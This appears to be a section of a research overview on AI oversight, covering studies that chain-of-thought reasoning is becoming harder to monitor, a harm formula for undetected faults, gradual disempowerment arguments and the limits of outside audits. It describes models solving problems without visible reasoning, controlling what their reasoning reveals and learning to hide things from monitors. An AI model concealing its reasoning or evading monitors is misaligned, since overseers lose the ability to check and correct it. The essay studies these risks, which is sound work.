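The reasoning that models write out before they answer is the closest thing to an explanation that a reviewer can get without special tools. AI monitors read it too. Two studies from late 2026 suggest this reasoning is becoming less useful.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what that reasoning reveals. They report that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor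 through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

This is awkward for developers because predicting text better is the basic aim of training. Draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading laboratory to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release, also found that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

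Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and the reasoning improved in all three. The extra training also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, which matters because a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide things from it. But most of these results come from faults that researchers induced on purpose, and it is too early to say whether the method would work in the largest commercial models.

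Other trends also favour human oversight. Researchers can interpret more of a model's neurons than they thought possible a year ago, and proof checkers can certify some results so people don't have to trust the model. Neither yet covers a typical agent's work on a large software project.

### Growth in exposure and growth in harm

All these measures concern exposure, the amount of work in which an undetected fault could occur and the difficulty of checking it. Harm also depends on how often faults go undetected and how much damage each one does:

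$$\text{harm}=\text{amount of work}\times\text{undetected faults per unit}\times\text{damage per fault}.$$

If engineers produce eight times as much code, the number of undetected faults stays the same only if the rate per line falls to an eighth. Models have improved so quickly that such a drop isn't absurd, but no company has published the rate.

Exposure is clearly growing, but the evidence on harm is much less clear. At the company whose developers doubled their output, the share of changes they had to undo fell slightly. Attackers exploit about the same share of known vulnerabilities as before, although the total has doubled. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but it didn't come from a repair loop. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That would fit with people losing track of their work, but it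 is only one person's remark.

Stable figures can't rule out an accumulation of faults, because they don't include undetected ones. But someone could use this reasoning to reconcile any figures with the argument, so growing harm from repair loops is still a prediction. It is fairly plausible where exposure grows quickly and nobody makes independent checks.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe the most far-reaching version of the worry, which doesn't involve hidden faults. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without them. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. People influence these systems by being needed, as well as through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting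 a company.

If AI did most of the work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. Strikes would have little effect, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change could make the others worse. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use their money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that let them replace more.

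Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay prosperous but no longer direct the economy, and a worse one in which they can't meet their basic needs. They think this loss of influence could be irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between companies and between states.

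A repair loop is a small example of the same process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind companies without it, and people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over. The billing company would face the first pressure if its comprehension gate halved its output. Anthropic's position is some real evidence of that pressure. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but says that pausing alone would accomplish much less.

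This is the strongest long-run version of the argument because it assumes little about the technology. Models wouldn't have to be opaque, share errors or pursue goals of their own. Critics have concentrated on how much it assumes about society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because AI companies need chip factories, power grids, investors and courts. If institutions decayed as badly as the scenario suggests, AI development might well suffer too.

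It is also uncertain whether governments neglect people whose labour they don't need. Norway has drawn enormous revenue from oil and remained a democracy with generous public services. But it had strong institutions before it found the oil, and plenty of other oil states have treated their citizens badly. This suggests that the outcome depends a lot on the laws and habits people establish beforehand.

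A less sweeping version of the risk, which would require much less than the end of human influence over the economy, is closer to what repair loops might cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a system until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. For example, a hospital group or a bank might work well for years with software that only AI agents can maintain, then find during a long outage that nobody on the staff can keep it running.

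### What outside auditors could check

Six American companies have agreed to let outsiders examine some of their work. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

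Auditors could check whether a safety team exists and whether the company follows its own procedures. With access to the right records, they could also find out how much of the AI-written code people read before it goes into use, and whether the model that reviews a change is related to the one that wrote it. They could plant faults in a copy of the code and count how many the company's AI reviewers pass. Outsiders mostly lack figures on repair loops today, and these checks would produce them.

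They couldn't certify that a model has no hidden tendency to misbehave, because nobody has a method for that. They also couldn't count the faults that no available tool detects. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An annual visit would contribute little to monitoring models in use.

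The public may learn less than the auditors do. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it see a good deal of confidential material but kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Naam called this irresponsible. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones rested on missing evidence, so readers knew which conclusions they had to accept without seeing all the evidence. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and even METR's researchers, who had seen it, were uncertain how to put it together.

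Auditors will face the same volume of material as everyone else. If they use AI agents to read the logs, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in, the auditors will need to check a sample themselves. Otherwise the audit will rely on unchecked AI work, which is the weakness it is supposed to look for.
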